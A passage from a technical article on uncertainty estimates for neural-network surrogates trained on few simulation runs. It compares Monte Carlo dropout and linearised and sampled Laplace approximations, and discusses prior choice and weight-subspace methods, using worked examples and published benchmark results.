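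The pooled variance is the average dropout variance of the networks plus the variance between their mean predictions. Suppose each network has a dropout standard deviation of 0.07 everywhere, and the standard deviation between their means is 0.02 near the data and 0.3 in the gap. The pooled standard deviations are then about 0.07 and 0.31. All of the widening comes from the disagreement between networks, which is what a deep ensemble measures. Djupskås and colleagues got a shape even closer to the Bayesian methods when they left dropout out of training. Pooling also requires training several networks, whereas Monte Carlo dropout was attractive because it took little computation.

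## How can the Laplace approximation be both too wide and too narrow?

Unlike Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation has a variance term that depends on where the training runs are, so its bands can narrow near the runs and widen in the gaps between them. With little data, however, the width in the gaps comes mostly from the prior, which the user has to choose for weights that have no physical meaning. Depending on that choice, the band can be many times too wide or many times too narrow. Some common shortcuts in the calculation also make the same band too wide in some places and too narrow in others.

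### A Gaussian around the trained weights

David MacKay developed the method for neural networks in 1992. Training with squared error and weight decay minimises, up to a constant factor,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y_n - f(x_n,w)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\tau^2$ the prior variance of each weight. Apart from a constant, $L$ is the negative logarithm of the posterior, so the trained weights $\hat w$ sit at a peak of the posterior. The slope of $L$ is zero there, which leaves the curvature as the leading term nearby:

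$$L(w) \approx L(\hat w) + \tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^{\top} H\,(w-\hat w).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A density whose negative logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian, so the approximate posterior has mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. If the loss rises steeply in some direction, the variance in that direction is small. For a single weight with curvature 100, the standard deviation is 0.1.

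Faller and Martin (2025), in *Optimal Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe two obstacles. The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, and training usually ends at a saddle point instead of a minimum. In a direction where the loss curves downwards, the formula would give a negative variance. The usual remedy is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at $\hat w$, so that each entry gives the change in the output per unit change in one weight. The Hessian of the misfit is

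$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n} g(x_n)g(x_n)^{\top} - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n}\big(y_n-f(x_n,\hat w)\big)\nabla^2_w f(x_n,\hat w).$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first sum, which needs no second derivatives and can't produce a negative variance. Adding the prior precision $1/\tau^2$ gives the covariance that most people use:

$$\Sigma = \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g(x_n)g(x_n)^{\top} + \frac{1}{\tau^2} I\Big)^{-1}.$$

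### The band at a new input

There are two ways to turn this Gaussian into a band. Sampled Laplace draws sets of weights from it and runs the real network with each. Linearised Laplace replaces the network by its first-order expansion around the trained weights,

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w) = f(x,\hat w) + g(x)^{\top}(w-\hat w),$$

which is linear in the weights but can still curve in $x$. No sampling is necessary, because the prediction is exactly Gaussian. Its mean is the trained network's output and its variance is

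$$g(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,g(x),$$

plus $\sigma^2$ if the band has to cover a new noisy measurement. The variance is large when the output at $x$ is sensitive to combinations of weights that the training runs did not determine.

This is also a Gaussian process with covariance function $c(x,x') = \tau^2 g(x)^{\top}g(x')$. The variance takes the familiar form

$$c(x,x) - \mathbf{c}_x^{\top}\,(C+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{c}_x.$$

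Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, note that this form requires inverting an $N \times N$ matrix instead of a $P \times P$ one, which is far smaller when data are scarce. Chavare's crash network has 6.07 million weights, so its full covariance matrix would have 37 trillion entries. For a single output, such as the maximum intrusion, the gradients at its 85 training designs take about 2 GB in single precision, and the matrix to invert is 85 by 85. Many of the approximations described below were designed for large training sets, and a surrogate with few runs and few outputs may not need them.

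### Directions that no run determines

Each run with a scalar output adds one matrix $g(x_n)g(x_n)^{\top}$ to the curvature, and that matrix is nonzero along only one direction in weight space. $N$ runs therefore determine at most $N$ directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the eigenvalue of the sum of these matrices along direction $j$, the posterior variance along it is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_j/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2}.$$

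In a flat direction, $\lambda_j$ is zero and the variance stays at its prior value, $\tau^2$. One network in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) has 2,701 weights and 50 training points, so at least 2,651 of its directions, or 98%, keep their prior variance.

A model with two weights shows the effect on the band. Let $f = a x_1 + b x_2$, with one training run at $(1,0)$, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a prior variance of 1 for both weights. The run determines $a$ and contains no information about $b$:

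$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $(1,0)$ the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/101}$, or about 0.1. At $(0,1)$ it is 1.0, which is just the prior standard deviation. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the result would hardly change at $(1,0)$ but would rise to 10 at $(0,1)$. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, it would be about 0.07 at $(1,0)$ and 0.1 at $(0,1)$, so the function would seem almost equally well determined at both points.

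The posterior of this linear model is exact, so none of this is an error of inference. An ordinary Gaussian process also returns to its prior away from the data. But its prior variance describes the output directly, so an engineer who knows that intrusions vary between 100 and 250 mm can set it sensibly. The prior variance of a network's weights affects the output only through the gradient $g(x)$. Before any data are seen, the standard deviation of the linearised output is $\tau$ times the length of $g(x)$, so the same $\tau$ gives different bands for different architectures.

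### Why sampling can ruin a good prediction

Moving the weights along a flat direction leaves the linearised model's output at the training inputs unchanged, but it usually changes the real network's output there, because the direction is flat only to first order.

Take $f = ab$, with data that fix the product at 1 almost exactly and trained weights $a = b = 1$. The gradient is $(1,1)$, so the data determine the direction $(1,1)$ and leave $(1,-1)$ flat. A step of length $t$ along the flat direction gives

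$$\Big(1+\frac{t}{\sqrt2}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{t}{\sqrt2}\Big) = 1-\frac{t^2}{2}.$$

With a prior variance of 1, $t^2$ averages 1, so the mean prediction of the samples falls from 1 to 0.5. The standard deviation of their predictions is about 0.7, even though the data fix the product $ab$. Linearised Laplace still predicts 1, with almost no spread. The exact posterior also predicts almost exactly 1, because its weights follow the curve $ab = 1$. The samples miss this value because the Gaussian extends along a straight line that leaves the curve.

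The error grows with the number of weights. Suppose the output is a sum of 50 such products that add up to 1, with the same prior variance. Nearly all of the 100 directions are flat, so each product of two random deviations has a variance of about 1, and the standard deviation of the sum is about 7, even at the training input.

When residuals are small, the term that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out is negligible along directions that the data determine, but not along flat ones. In the example with one product, the prior pulls the weights slightly towards zero, leaving a tiny residual of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The Hessian divides this residual by $\sigma^2$, which gives $1/\tau^2$, as large as the prior precision. The exact Hessian would therefore halve the variance along $(1,-1)$, and the samples would average 0.75 instead of 0.5.

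Neil Lawrence described this failure, severe underfitting with the Laplace approximation, in a 2001 doctoral thesis. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network of 50 tanh units on two clusters of points from a noisy sine wave. They left sampled Laplace out of their plot because its error bars "completely fill the figure". Linearised Laplace, which uses the same Gaussian, gave narrow error bars at the clusters and wide ones between them, much like Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

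They then compared the two methods on standard regression datasets. They split each dataset once at random and once by sorting the points by one input and holding out the middle third, so that the test points lay in a gap in the training data. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) for networks with one hidden layer.

| Dataset | Linearised, random split | Sampled, random split | Linearised, gap | Sampled, gap |
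|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 1.01 | 3.75 | 1.33 | 3.95 |
| Energy | 0.82 | 2.77 | 6.49 | 14.08 |
| Naval | −6.40 | −3.19 | 15.66 | −2.20 |
| Protein | 2.89 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 3.08 |

On random splits, sampling made the score much worse on yacht, energy and naval, and made almost no difference on protein. The energy and naval data come from simulators and have very little noise, so any spread that sampling adds worsens the score. Surrogates usually learn from simulators too, so they are likely to have the same problem.

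The gap results are more mixed than Foong and colleagues suggest when they conclude that linearised Laplace avoids catastrophic results. Linearised Laplace did far better than the trained network with a constant noise band, which scored 105 on energy and 260 on naval. But its score on naval rose by 22 between the random splits and the gap. If the width of the bands had stayed the same, that rise would mean a typical error of nearly seven predicted standard deviations. Sampled Laplace did better there, probably because its excess width happened to cover the errors. With two hidden layers, linearised Laplace did better, scoring 21 against 52 for sampled. Linearising therefore fixes the prediction and removes much of the excess width, but the remaining band can be far too narrow in a gap.

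Immer and colleagues explain why linearising helps. If the network were linear in its weights, its second derivatives would be zero and the Gauss-Newton matrix would be its exact Hessian. Using that matrix therefore gives the posterior of the linearised model, so samples from it should be passed through that model rather than the original network.

They also show a failure caused by a skewed posterior rather than flat directions. A two-weight model learned a step from class 0 to class 1. The exact posterior contained only rising steps, but the symmetric Gaussian approximation extended to negative slopes. Weights sampled from that region gave a falling curve in the real model but a reasonable one in the linearised model.

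The effect was large on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The trained network alone classified 80.92% of the images correctly. Using the same Gaussian, linearised Laplace and sampled Laplace classified 81.37% and 21.74% correctly, respectively. This seems to conflict with *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, in which Ritter, Botev and Barber obtained useful uncertainty estimates from a layer-wise version of the method. Immer and colleagues attribute the difference to dampening, an extra step in that work which can shrink the covariance. When they added dampening, sampled Laplace's accuracy rose to 80.78%. Dampening thus makes the Gaussian narrow enough for its samples to stay close to the trained weights, but the resulting width has little to do with how uncertain those weights are.

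The linearised band can still be wrong even though its posterior and predictions belong to the same model, because that model only approximates the network. If plausible sets of weights lie far from the trained ones, the first-order expansion may describe their predictions poorly. The expansion also needs smooth activations. Foong and colleagues found sudden jumps in the band with ReLU units, because the gradient $g(x)$ jumps wherever a unit switches on, and they used tanh for their Laplace experiments.

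Edeling and Coveney saw the same trade-off in 2026. On a noisy sum of two sine waves, they started with the most strongly curved directions and added more weakly curved ones until the band covered enough held-out points. With 1,000 training points, sampling along the weakly curved directions shifted the mean prediction and made the bands too wide. Linearising the network restored the trained prediction and narrowed the bands, but they then covered too few points.

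### Why the band can be too narrow

A Gaussian around one set of trained weights describes only the solution that training reached. Missing some of the other solutions doesn't affect the predictions. In the product example, $a = b = -1$ gives the same function as $a = b = 1$, and swapping two hidden units never changes a network's output. Missing other solutions matters when they fit the runs equally well but predict different values in a gap between runs. Dropout networks that Djupskås and colleagues trained from different starts disagreed in this way.

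One remedy is to build a separate Laplace approximation around each of several trained networks and combine them. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Laplace and other methods that describe a single solution, and calibration generally improved. The tasks were large image and text problems, and Laplace was applied only to the last layer, so this is indirect evidence for small surrogates. Training several networks also loses some of the computation that Laplace saves.

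Shortcuts in the covariance matrix can be just as harmful. The cheapest version keeps only the diagonal of the curvature and ignores all relationships between weights. Consider a straight line $f = a + bz$ with one run at $z = 1$, noise of 0.1 and prior variance 1. The run fixes the sum $a+b$ but not the difference, and the precision matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 101 & 100\\ 100 & 101\end{pmatrix}.$$

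The full calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.10 at $z = 1$ and 1.41 at $z = -1$, where the prediction is $a - b$. If the user discards the off-diagonal entries before inverting the matrix, both weights seem well determined, and the standard deviation becomes 0.14 at both inputs. The band is then 40% too wide at the run and ten times too narrow at $z = -1$. If the user instead inverts the full matrix and then keeps only the diagonal of the covariance, the standard deviation is 1.0 at both inputs, which is ten times too wide at the run and somewhat too narrow at $z = -1$.

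Foong and colleagues give the same explanation for ReLU networks. A network with two hidden units joins two data clusters with a kinked line, and many kink positions fit the data equally well. Moving a kink without worsening the fit requires coordinated changes to weights in both layers. A method that treats weights as independent must either worsen the fit or fix the kinks in place.

Layer-wise versions keep the correlations between weights in the same layer but drop those between layers. On CIFAR-10, Immer and colleagues measured an average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 8.4 percentage points with the layer-wise version and 1.7 points with the Gaussian process form. Although the Gaussian process form used only 3,200 training images, it had the smaller gap, which they credit to its full covariance. On small classification datasets, linearised Laplace scored worse with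 the diagonal version than with the full one in all eight cases, and much worse in several. On a dataset of vehicle shapes, for example, the negative log-likelihood was 0.43 with the full version and 0.62 with the diagonal one.

The noise variance is another source of overconfidence. When users don't know it, they often estimate it from the training residuals,

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y_n-f(x_n,\hat w)\big)^2,$$

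as Edeling and Coveney do for a dataset of concrete strengths. A network with far more weights than runs can drive these residuals almost to zero even when the measurements are noisy. Completely flat directions are unaffected, but those that the runs determine only weakly suffer badly. Suppose $\lambda_j = 0.01$ and $\tau^2 = 1$. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior standard deviation along that direction is 0.71. If overfitting lowers the noise estimate to 0.01, it falls to 0.10. A direction that the runs barely touch now seems well determined, and the band in any gap that depends on it becomes up to seven times too narrow.

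MacKay's correction divides the sum of squared residuals by $N-\gamma$ instead of $N$. Here $\gamma$ is the effective number of directions that the data determine,

$$\gamma = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

With 50 runs and $\gamma = 45$, the estimated noise variance rises tenfold. But when the network fits every run, $\gamma$ approaches $N$ and the residuals approach zero, so the estimate becomes a ratio of two numbers near zero. A noise level near zero is correct for the outputs of a deterministic simulator, but it also makes the inference treat the network's fit as exact, including any misfit that comes from the network itself.

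### Choosing the prior variance

As with dropout, the weight decay used in training already implies a prior. If the training loss is the average of half the squared errors plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, the matching prior variance is

$$\tau^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{N\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, 50 runs and noise of 0.1, the prior variance is 2. Reducing the noise to 0.01 lowers the prior variance to 0.02 and makes the linearised band ten times narrower in a region without data. Without weight decay, the implied prior variance is infinite, and the band is infinitely wide wherever the gradient has a component in a flat direction.

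Many users therefore choose $\tau^2$ separately after training. The trained weights are then no longer the peak of the posterior that the formula assumes, although Edeling and Coveney note that people commonly accept this. Immer and colleagues describe how to correct it by solving for the posterior peak of the linearised model after training. That problem has no local minima, but solving it is only practical for small networks.

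Immer and colleagues choose the prior precision by its likelihood on validation data. A team with 50 runs can spare few for this, and a random validation set mostly tests inputs close to other runs, where the prior matters least. The alternative is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. It needs no held-out runs. With the Laplace approximation and the trained weights held fixed, the part that depends on $\tau^2$ is

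$$-\frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac12\sum_j\log\Big(1+\frac{\tau^2\lambda_j}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The first term favours a prior wide enough to make the trained weights plausible. The second penalises a prior much wider than the data require. The maximum satisfies

$$\tau^2 = \frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

When data are scarce, this equation can make the prior much wider than the weights, because all $P$ weights contribute to the numerator but the denominator can't exceed $N$. In a network with 2,701 weights of typical size 0.1, $\lVert\hat w\rVert^2$ is about 27. With 50 runs, $\tau^2$ is then at least 0.54, so the prior standard deviation is at least 0.73, more than seven times the typical size of the weights. Edeling and Coveney found that applying the criterion to all the weights gave excessively high prior variances, and they now apply it only within the directions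 they keep.

Proper weight decay would reduce the problem, because it shrinks the weights along directions that the data do not determine. Without it, the weights largely keep their random initial values along those directions, and these values shift the marginal likelihood toward a wide prior.

The criterion can also fail in the opposite direction. The earlier example, $f = ax_1 + bx_2$ with one run at $(1,0)$ and noise of 0.1, is linear, so the marginal likelihood is exact. It is highest when $\tau^2 + \sigma^2 = y^2$. If the run gives $y = 1$, the prior standard deviation and the band's standard deviation at $(0,1)$ are both 0.99. If it gives $y = 0.2$, both are 0.17. If it gives $y = 0.05$, the best prior variance is zero and the band has zero width everywhere. The output at $(1,0)$ therefore determines the uncertainty at $(0,1)$, even though the run contains no information about $f$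 there.

More runs make the estimate of $\tau^2$ steadier, but using a single $\tau^2$ for all weights still assumes that the weights the data don't determine vary as much as the ones they do. Even if that assumption is true, a variance estimated from $\gamma$ Gaussian values has a relative standard error of roughly $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$, which is 20% for 50 well-determined directions and 50% for eight.

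### Far from the data

Outside the range of the training runs, the activation function determines how the band grows. Far enough away along any line, a ReLU network is a linear function of its inputs. Its gradient with respect to the weights, $g(x)$, also grows linearly, so the standard deviation of linearised Laplace does too. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig showed in 2020 that this helps in classification, because a classifier's confidence depends on the ratio of its output to its uncertainty. When both grow at the same rate, confidence levels off instead of approaching 100%.

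Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, point out that regression lacks this protection. Suppose the true function stays level while the network's prediction rises by 2 per unit of distance and its standard deviation rises by 0.5. The error is then close to four standard deviations at every large distance, so the uncertainty band can miss the true function there even though it widens without limit.

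They were interested in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a surrogate's prediction and uncertainty to choose the next experiment in a search for the best design. Since both keep growing away from the data, the search can move further and further out. They recommend setting bounds on the inputs and spreading the initial runs randomly inside them. Most engineering surrogates already have such bounds, but when there are many inputs, the corners of the bounded region can still be far from any of 50 runs.

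### The case for using it

The main practical advantage of the Laplace approximation is that it can be applied to a network that is already trained. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) call it arguably the simplest family of approximations for neural network posteriors, but note that it is less popular than variational methods and deep ensembles. A user with 50 runs has to compute one gradient per run and invert a 50 by 50 matrix. A deep ensemble of five requires training five networks, and Monte Carlo dropout requires dropout during training and many passes for every prediction.

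Linearised Laplace also leaves the prediction unchanged, so a team that has already checked a surrogate's accuracy can add error bars without reducing that accuracy. However, the band is always centred on that one network's prediction, whereas averaging an ensemble can reduce the prediction's error.

In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) applied the Laplace approximation to a trained classifier of faults in power-grid signals, without retraining it. They measured how much the explanations of the classifier's decisions varied across the posterior. When they restricted the calculation to the last layer, producing an explanation took about as long as it did with no uncertainty estimate.

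The most encouraging evidence for small training sets comes from optimisation tests by Kristiadi and colleagues. They started with 20 random points on each of three problems. Two were standard test functions with two inputs, and the third had 784 inputs and required the search to reproduce an image of a handwritten digit. Linearised Laplace matched or beat a tuned Gaussian process on all three. On the image problem, linearised Laplace found a close match within a few steps, while the Gaussian process did about as badly as random search. They tuned the prior by marginal likelihood, and tuning it once after each training run worked about as well as tuning it throughout training and took less computation.

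These tests measured how good a design the search found, not how often the error band contained the true value. Kristiadi and colleagues credit the gains to the networks' more accurate predictions. A search can succeed with poor error bars if the predictions are good enough, so the results are stronger evidence that Laplace is useful for optimisation than that its bands are reliable.

The classical theory of the Laplace approximation does not apply directly to neural networks, because they have flat directions and many separate solutions. In *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) therefore interpret the Laplace posterior as a local description around one trained solution. They prove that versions of the method that treat only some of the weights as uncertain underestimate even this local variance.

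## What is lost when only a few weight directions are treated as uncertain?

A network with 2,701 weights has 2,701 independent directions in which its weights could be wrong. Subspace methods treat only $k$ of these directions as uncertain and fix the rest at their trained values:

$$w = \hat w + Bz.$$

The $k$ columns of the matrix $B$ are the chosen directions, and $z$ holds the $k$ numbers that remain uncertain. Fixing the other directions reduces computation and removes many of the flat directions that make sampled Laplace bands far too wide. But the band then omits uncertainty from the fixed directions, which are often the ones that should widen it between runs when data are scarce.

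Treating only a few weight directions as uncertain saves little computation for a surrogate with one output trained on 50 runs, because full linearised Laplace only has to invert a 50 by 50 matrix. Subspaces are more useful when a surrogate has thousands of outputs, or when the user wants to run an accurate sampler, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, in 20 dimensions instead of thousands.

### Which directions to keep

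The simplest choice is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The earlier layers are then fixed and the output is linear in the uncertain weights, so sampled and linearised predictions agree. But in a network with one input and two hidden layers of 50 units, the last layer has only 51 of the 2,701 weights. Fifty runs leave at least 2,651 weight directions undetermined in the whole network, though they may leave only one undetermined in the last layer. The earlier layers also control where the fitted curve bends, so a last-layer uncertainty band doesn't include uncertainty about the position of a bend.

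Other methods select individual weights from anywhere in the network, such as those with the largest values or the largest estimated posterior variances. Raha and colleagues propose two further rules. Gradient-Laplace keeps the weights to which the output is most sensitive, as measured by their average squared gradients. Greedy-Laplace starts with twice as many of these weights and uses the correlations between them to choose which half to keep.

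A direction can also combine many weights. *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) continues training an already trained network at a high, constant learning rate and saves the weights after each pass through the data. It then uses principal component analysis to choose the directions along which the saved weights vary most.

*Learning Active Subspaces for Effective and Scalable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes a method that chooses directions by the network's sensitivity instead. Jantre, Urban and colleagues repeatedly add random noise to the trained weights and compute the gradient of the output at a random training point. The directions along which these gradients are largest on average form the "active subspace". A second version uses the gradient of the training loss. Edeling and Coveney keep the directions in which the training loss curves most strongly at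 the trained weights. Faller and Martin look for the directions that best reproduce the full linearised Laplace covariance.

### Why fixing weights narrows the band

Raha and colleagues define an idealised predictive variance, which is the linearised Laplace variance averaged over new inputs, with averages over the whole input distribution replacing averages over the training runs. They proved (Theorem 1) that if a subset of weights $S$ lies inside another subset $S'$, treating only the weights in $S$ as uncertain gives a variance no larger than treating those in $S'$ as uncertain. The shortfall from full Laplace therefore shrinks or stays the same as the subset grows.

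There is a short way to see why. Let $\Omega$ be the precision matrix, the inverse of the Laplace covariance, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output at a new input. The full variance is the largest value of a simple expression:

$$g^{\top}\Omega^{-1}g = \max_u\,\big(2\,g^{\top}u - u^{\top}\Omega\,u\big).$$

Fixing a weight forces the matching entry of $u$ to be zero. The maximum is then over fewer choices of $u$, so it cannot increase.

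Take two weights with

$$\Omega = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = (1,1).$$

The maximum is at $u = (1/3, 1/3)$, which gives the full variance of 0.667. With the second weight fixed, the maximum is at $u = (1/2, 0)$ and the variance falls to 0.5, which makes the band about 13% narrower.

This argument holds at each input separately, and for any set of directions, not only subsets of weights. Faller and Martin had already proved this more general version in 2025. The result assumes linearised predictions and the same prior and noise level for every subspace. A smaller subspace can give a wider band if a user chooses a new prior variance for each subspace, or samples the original network instead of its linearised version.

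At a single input, no variance is lost if the subspace contains the $u$ that attains the maximum, which is $\Omega^{-1}g$. In the example, this is the direction $(1,1)$. Keeping only that direction gives the full variance of 0.667, while keeping only one of the weights gives less.

Faller and Martin extend this idea to many inputs. They stack the gradients at $n$ chosen inputs into a matrix $J$ and compute the covariance of the predictions, $J\Omega^{-1}J^{\top}$. If $U_k$ holds the $k$ leading eigenvectors of this covariance, the best subspace is

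$$B = \Omega^{-1}J^{\top}U_k.$$

No other subspace with $k$ directions reproduces the covariance at those inputs more closely, measured by the sum of squared differences between the entries.

### The loss is greatest away from the runs

The earlier straight-line example, $f = a + bz$, has one run at $z = 1$, noise of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1 for both weights. Full Laplace gives a standard deviation of 0.10 at the run and 1.41 at $z = -1$. If the user fixes $b$ and treats only $a$ as uncertain, the standard deviation is 0.10 at both inputs, which is correct at the run but 14 times too small at $z = -1$. This happens because fixing $b$ makes the run appear to determine $a$, although it determines only the sum $a + b$.

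In large networks, each run also constrains the weights only along its own gradient. The gradient at a new input is the sum of a combination of the training gradients and a part $g_\perp$ that is perpendicular to all of them. The runs do not constrain the weights along $g_\perp$, so this part adds $\tau^2\lVert g_\perp\rVert^2$ to the full linearised variance, where $\tau^2$ is the prior variance of each weight. This term widens the uncertainty band in gaps between runs. The directions of highest curvature are combinations of the training gradients, so a subspace built from those directions omits the term.

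Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026), in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*, criticise the same omission. The usual low-rank approximation assigns zero variance to all unexplored directions, including those with the largest posterior variance. They estimate the missing variance and spread it almost evenly over the omitted directions. On a small image classifier with 11,878 weights, the result matched the calibration of exact Laplace within the standard errors. With 50 runs and one output, the missing variance does not need to be estimated, because once the subspace contains all 50 training gradients, every remaining direction has exactly the prior variance. However, the width of the uncertainty intervals in the gaps between training points then depends on the choice of prior, as it does in full Laplace.

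A rule for selecting weights can fail in the same way if it uses only the training inputs. In the earlier example $f = ax_1 + bx_2$, with one run at $(1,0)$, the output at that run depends only on $a$, so Gradient-Laplace keeps $a$. The band at $(0,1)$ then has zero width, while full Laplace gives a standard deviation of 1.0. An older rule, which Raha and colleagues call Subnet Diagonal, keeps the weights with the smallest curvature, so it would keep $b$ and give the same band at $(0,1)$ as full Laplace.

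This seems to contradict another theorem by Raha and colleagues. They prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, Gradient-Laplace becomes the best possible selection rule as $N$ grows, and Subnet Diagonal the worst. But the theorem assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it has little bearing on gaps in the training data. It also requires $k^3\log P$ to be small compared with $N$. For ten weights out of 2,701, $k^3\log P$ is about 7,900, so the theorem doesn't apply to a surrogate trained on 50 runs.

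Computing a gradient requires an input but no simulation result. Raha and colleagues allow Gradient-Laplace to use a separate set of inputs, and Faller and Martin's formula works for any set. An engineer can therefore include unsimulated designs that fall in the gaps.

Faller and Martin's experiments show why the choice of inputs matters. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on 15 kinds of corrupted images. The best possible subspace, built from the test inputs and the exact covariance, still reproduced the full Laplace covariance well. Subspaces built from training images and approximate covariances did worse, and for some corruptions, including fog and changes in brightness, all of them performed badly.

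Directions from the training path have a similar weakness. Without weight decay, each training step moves the weights along a combination of gradients at training points. If the network were linear in its weights, the path would never move in directions that the training data leave undetermined. Real networks are not linear, so their paths can move in some of these directions. Jantre and colleagues trained networks on 50 or 100 noisy points from a sum of two sine waves and sampled the posterior within 20 directions. The uncertainty bands from active subspaces looked much like those from sampling all the weights, but the bands from the training path were too narrow. A tendency for the path to miss undetermined directions would help explain this.

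The advantage was less clear on standard datasets. On concrete strengths, nominal 95% bands covered 92% of test points with either version of the active subspace, 89% with the training path and 85% with fixed weights. On building energy data, all the methods covered 100%. On yacht data, the network with fixed weights covered 95% and the subspace methods 98% to 99%. All the networks also learned a noise variance for each input, which probably accounts for most of the coverage, since even with fixed weights the bands covered at least 85% of test points on every dataset.

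### Reproducing Laplace or covering the truth

A small subspace can reproduce the full Laplace covariance closely. In Faller and Martin's regression tests on networks with about 18,000 weights, the best possible subspace often needed fewer than 1% as many directions as there were weights. Selecting individual weights was much less efficient. On handwritten digits, it took more than 9,000 of the network's 12,458 weights to reduce the error substantially.

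The exception was the building energy dataset, where selecting weights worked better than the practical low-rank methods. About 92% of that network's weights had almost no effect on the output at any data point, so a small subset could include nearly all the weights that mattered. This dataset also had the smallest training set of the regression tests, with 514 points, so selecting weights may work better for a surrogate than the image results suggest.

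However, an approximation that reproduces the Laplace band exactly also reproduces any errors in it. Faller and Martin also measured the negative log-likelihood on test data. On most datasets it got worse as they added directions, and full Laplace scored worst. They considered it implausible that an approximation could be more accurate than full Laplace, and concluded that the score was unsuitable for ranking subspaces.

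Their explanation for the scores is partly convincing. They estimated the noise variance from the training errors. If the errors on test data are about the same size, the estimated noise already accounts for all of them, and any added weight uncertainty makes the band too wide. For a constant added variance, the best value is

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{test}} - \hat\sigma^2,$$

the mean squared test error minus the estimated noise variance. But when they gave the method the true noise level in a synthetic example, full Laplace still scored worse than its approximations. The full band was probably too wide there, and dropping directions happened to correct some of the excess. The example by Deshpande and colleagues, in which a worse approximation to the posterior gave better predictions, shows that this is quite possible. For a network that overfits 50 runs, $\hat\sigma^2$ is near zero and the test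 error is large, so the same formula favours more weight uncertainty and a small subspace would score badly.

Raha and colleagues tested coverage on two large datasets. The first task, YearPredictionMSD, is to predict a song's release year from 90 audio features, with 463,715 songs for training. The second is to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups, using a network with 1.7 million weights. They treated between 50 and 10,000 weights as uncertain. On the songs, the coverage of nominal 95% bands from Gradient-Laplace and Greedy-Laplace approached that of a deep ensemble when the subsets were large enough. Subnet Diagonal's coverage was too low at every subset size. The results on the photographs were similar.

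This test doesn't measure coverage of the truth either, because Raha and colleagues counted a band as correct if it contained the prediction of a stronger reference network. For the songs, the reference had the same architecture and training data but was trained for longer. If both networks make the same mistake, a narrow band around it still counts as correct. Both datasets are also far from small, so the result mainly confirms that Raha and colleagues' rules lose less of the Laplace variance than older ones.

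Raha and colleagues also measured the harm from narrow bands. A program repeatedly chose among five options, using a network with 11,001 weights to predict their rewards. One option gave a reward of 50 instead of 1, but only in a region covering 9.75% of the inputs, so the program had to explore to find it. The table gives the total reward lost over 16,000 rounds, compared with always choosing the best option.

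| Weights treated as uncertain | 100 weights | 500 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest curvature (Subnet Diagonal) | 47,185 | 33,796 |
| Last weights in the network | 35,340 | 30,556 |
| Gradient-Laplace | 38,177 | 8,212 |
| Greedy-Laplace | 21,569 | 8,617 |

A network with no weight uncertainty lost 43,299, and one with uncertainty only in its last layer lost 30,266. The standard errors are a few hundred for the two results below 9,000 and roughly 6,000 to 8,000 for the others. Gradient-Laplace with 100 weights was therefore not detectably better than ignoring uncertainty in this test. With 500 weights, it lost less than a quarter as much.

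### How weak directions distort the bands

A subspace also limits the width of the band near the data. In a linearised network with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average variance at the training inputs can't exceed

$$\frac{k\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

for any choice of $k$ directions. With two directions, 50 runs and noise of 0.1, the average standard deviation there is at most 0.02. Users often respond by weakening the influence of the data on the posterior. This is called tempering, and it amounts to dividing the log-likelihood by a temperature $T$ before applying Bayes' rule. The standard posterior has $T = 1$, and higher temperatures give wider bands. According to Faller and Martin, the 2019 work on training paths needed tempering because its uncertainties were otherwise too small.

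Edeling and Coveney studied this choice in detail. Along each direction that they keep, the posterior variance is

$$\frac{1}{\beta\bar\lambda_j + 1/\tau^2},$$

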